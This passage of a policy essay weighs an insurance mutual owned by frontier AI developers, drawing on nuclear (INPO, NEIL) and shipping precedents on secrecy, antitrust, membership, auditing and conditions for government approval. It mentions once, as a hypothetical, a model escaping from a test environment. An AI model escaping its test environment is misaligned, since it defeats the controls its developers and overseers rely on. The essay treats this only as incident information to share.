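
INPO reports that unplanned and extended shutdowns have become much rarer over the past decade and that safety systems have become more reliable. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), NEI, the industry's trade association, makes a similar claim about the previous twenty years and credits the operators, the NRC and INPO together. Both accounts come from the industry, and neither shows how much of the improvement INPO caused.

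INPO's account of failing generators at least shows how it can help. Generator failures that stopped or limited a plant's production doubled between 1999 and 2003. Few operators would have seen enough failures of their own to notice the trend, but INPO had data from every operator. The industry started special inspections in 2004 and suspended them once performance improved.

Preventing these failures also made money for operators, because a plant earns nothing while shut down. Testing a new model is less likely to pay for itself, because it delays sales and customers may never notice the accident it prevented. AI developers would therefore have more reason than nuclear operators to resist their inspectors.

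INPO keeps its findings private. Members must not distribute its reports outside their own organisations and should avoid using them in lawsuits. INPO argues that operators would be less open with inspectors if outsiders could misuse the information. A public interest group tried to obtain some of the reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the NRC, but in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them. People who live near a plant therefore can't find out what score, from 1 to 5, its peers gave it.

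But the public can read the NRC's own inspection reports, which makes this secrecy easier to defend. If an AI mutual kept its findings private, the public might have no independent account of a developer's safety. The mutual would also have the same financial reason for secrecy as cyber insurers.

### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law may limit how far a mutual can supervise its members. Trout thinks the McCarran-Ferguson Act would protect a mutual from much of that law, but the Act covers only the business of insurance, and only to the extent that states regulate it. To decide what counts as the business of insurance, the Supreme Court considered in *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982) whether a practice spreads policyholders' risk, is integral to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and is limited to companies in the insurance industry. Pooling claims data to set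 premiums has a good chance of meeting these criteria. A rule that delayed every member's next model is more doubtful, because it would restrict competition in AI rather than in insurance.

Outside insurance, competitors can already share a good deal of technical safety information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that this statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of AI development or the timing of releases. A mutual would therefore run much less antitrust risk by telling its members how a model had escaped from a test environment than by telling them to delay a release.

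Some AI developers sought more protection from antitrust law in 2026, but their requests differed in scope. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a narrow waiver to let competitors coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. But in September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety and saw no need for a waiver.

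According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging", meaning that large companies wanted protection from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

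Kanter may be right about the law, but developers' lawyers still have to decide which cooperation counts as legitimate. According to an article in Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' worries about antitrust as a central reason for not cooperating more. The Justice Department and the FTC added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors.

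Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about AI security risks in good faith and make agreements for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing those risks. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach such an exemption to a larger defence bill. The Act's wording would help companies share warnings, but it might not cover a mutual's safety conditions, because those would also be meant to reduce claims.

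A mutual could instead ask for a business review, in which companies describe a plan and the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge it. This suits a mutual well, because the mutual would have to write down its rules before it started. Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of the antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". But a favourable answer would not stop a rejected applicant from suing, or protect rules that the mutual added later. An agreement to stop development would be even riskier, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent it.

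European regulators have dealt with a similar problem in shipping, where the mutual clubs share large claims and limit how they compete for one another's members. In 1999 the European Commission accepted this sharing because no club could provide such large cover alone. The clubs had first reduced the very high level of cover they all offered, which many shipowners did not want. The Commission opened another investigation in 2010 and closed it two years later without finding a breach. An AI mutual could make the same argument for sharing losses, since hardly any insurer will sell a developer $2 billion of cover. But it would need to justify each restriction on how its members develop and release their models separately.

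### How a new developer would get cover

If the law required frontier developers to carry insurance and only the mutual sold it, a new developer would need its competitors' permission to operate. But mutual insurers can have good reasons to be cautious about new members. For example, NEIL can charge each member a retrospective premium of up to ten times its annual premium, and it checks that members have enough capital to pay, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*.

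The same rule would help an AI mutual but make it harder to join. If five developers each paid $120 million a year for $2 billion of cover, the mutual could demand another $6 billion from them after a disaster, enough for three total losses. A start-up with $100 million of yearly revenue could not promise its $1.2 billion share. If the law reduced its required cover to $100 million, its premium at the same rate would be $6 million, and it would have to promise $60 million. Investors might provide that, but it would be more than half of the start-up's yearly revenue.

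The application process could also harm a newcomer. The newcomer would have to show an unreleased model to an insurer owned by its rivals, and the insurer could delay the model's launch just by asking more questions. A written deadline for decisions would help, as would a ban on passing applicants' technical information to members.

A refusal that was good for both safety and the members' profits would be harder to judge. Amodei argues that open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes, are harder to keep safe. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that some people, including the White House adviser David Sacks, say scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. A mutual run by companies that don't publish their weights might refuse to cover one that does. Because the refusal would respond to a real danger and also benefit the members,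 someone else would have to decide whether it was fair.

Risk retention groups may not exclude anyone from membership solely to give their members a competitive advantage. That rule would be too weak for a mutual owned by AI developers, because the mutual could nearly always cite some safety concern as well. A mutual that rejects a developer should have to show that it applied the same standard to its existing members.

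### Would private supervision displace public regulation?

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht worries that governments will neglect their own expertise if private bodies do most of the supervision. He accepts that, in theory, the private governance Ball favours could handle AI as an ordinary consumer technology while government kept a strong, narrow mandate for anything more serious. But he argues that officials could recognise a serious danger only by examining AI systems, which is much the same work as the private bodies would be doing. Once those bodies had dealt with the most pressing problems, politicians would have little reason to pay for a second set of experts. If one public agency did both jobs, the demand for everyday regulation would also help secure funding for the expertise needed in an emergency.

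In an article for The Dispatch, Leicht also compares private AI regulators to credit rating agencies, which governments relied on to assess risk, and asks whether these regulators would "risk another 2008". Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* adds that voluntary self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules by creating an appearance of accountability. Fathom promotes licensed verifiers instead, but its criticism fits a developer-owned mutual well.

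Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance* that he doesn't reject formal laws or the importance of the state. Trout calls the worry that private regulation could displace public regulation "very warranted" but replies that the two can support each other. The threat of government intervention can make private regulators stricter, and joint programmes can collect better data on incidents.

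The nuclear industry's history partly supports Trout. The NRC still inspects every plant more than four decades after operators founded INPO, which shows that private supervision need not weaken an established regulator. But Leicht worries that a government might never build a regulator, and the nuclear history offers little reassurance about that, because the NRC already existed and had the power to close plants when INPO began.

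State insurance regulators would not fill the gap either. CSIS points out that they monitor solvency and protect consumers, but don't generally decide which risks insurers should take. A commissioner could tell whether an AI mutual had enough money to pay a claim without knowing whether its engineers had tested a model properly. CSIS is uncomfortable leaving public safety standards to private companies that nobody elected, but argues that the alternative, detailed federal law, has often been impossible to pass or out of date by the time it was enacted. That is a fair reason to use insurers, but the government still needs to be able to check their work.

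### Who hires the auditors?

Outside auditors could provide some of that expertise. CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against agreed standards, so that insurers no longer had to rely on what developers told them. *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes a related compromise, in which private regulators would supply the technical skill that governments lack and governments would supply the democratic control that industry standards lack. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

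Illinois now requires audits, and California passed laws in 2026 on verification and on AI auditors. Connecticut created a pilot scheme that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations. A certificate from one of them would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

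The title refers to a weakness the Institute finds in these schemes. Developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. A certificate that helps in court would make this worse, because developers would value it even if the inspection behind it was poor. The Institute's alternative is compulsory insurance, under which the company judging developers would lose money when they cause harm.

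Having the insurer choose the auditors is a good solution if the insurer is independent. If developers own the insurer, they are still choosing their own auditors, but as a group. This is better than letting each developer hire its own, because the others would share the cost of a bad inspection. But it would not help if all of them preferred a weak standard. The government could keep the advantages of a mutual by licensing the auditors itself and assigning one to each developer, with the mutual paying them.

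### Conditions for government approval

A government that approves a mutual, protects it from antitrust law and requires developers to buy its policies could set conditions in return, starting with independent directors. These directors would be there to stop the owners from voting down precautions that cost them more than they save in claims. A majority of the board should have no financial ties to any member, and the members should not be able to dismiss these directors without the government's consent. A partial precedent at INPO is the independent National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which recruits former NRC executives and can withdraw accreditation from a plant's training programmes. The directors would also need to control the inspection budget, or the members could weaken inspections by refusing to pay for them.

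A public regulator should receive every full audit report, which would address secrecy like INPO's. The public should get a summary that leaves out trade secrets and details that would help attackers. Developers might be less candid if victims' lawyers could use the reports to prove negligence. Strict liability would reduce this problem because victims would not have to prove negligence.

Access to reports would not help if the mutual avoided writing them, so it also needs a duty to report dangerous incidents. That duty would counter the interest a liability insurer shares with its customers in hiding what went wrong. INPO's obligation to tell the NRC about broken rules is a useful model, but an AI mutual would have to report near misses that broke no rule as well. The mutual should also report any member that refuses a safety recommendation, because its owners might otherwise agree to excuse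 one another's refusals.

Open membership would protect newcomers from companies that want to keep them out. The mutual would have to publish its terms, give reasons for a refusal and allow appeals to a body its members don't control. That body would need technical experts and the power to uphold a refusal. Otherwise a reckless developer could get into the pool by claiming that its rivals had rejected it to avoid competition.

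Solvency rules would stop the owners from undercharging themselves and leaving victims unpaid. Trout's proposal to accept only highly rated insurers would help, but rating agencies, like insurers, have no history of AI catastrophes to work from. The government could also require minimum capital and an outside review of premiums. If the mutual relied on retrospective premiums, members could set some of the money aside in advance, in case a disaster left them unable to pay.

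Finally, the government needs the power to withdraw its approval if the mutual ignores the other conditions. That would be hard to do if every frontier developer had to be insured and nobody else sold the cover, because withdrawal would shut down the industry. The government would therefore need smaller penalties, such as replacing the directors, and another source of cover for the members. Trout's joint underwriting association could take over their policies, but only if regulators had prepared it in advance. Regulators would also need enough experts of their own to recognise when the mutual was failing.
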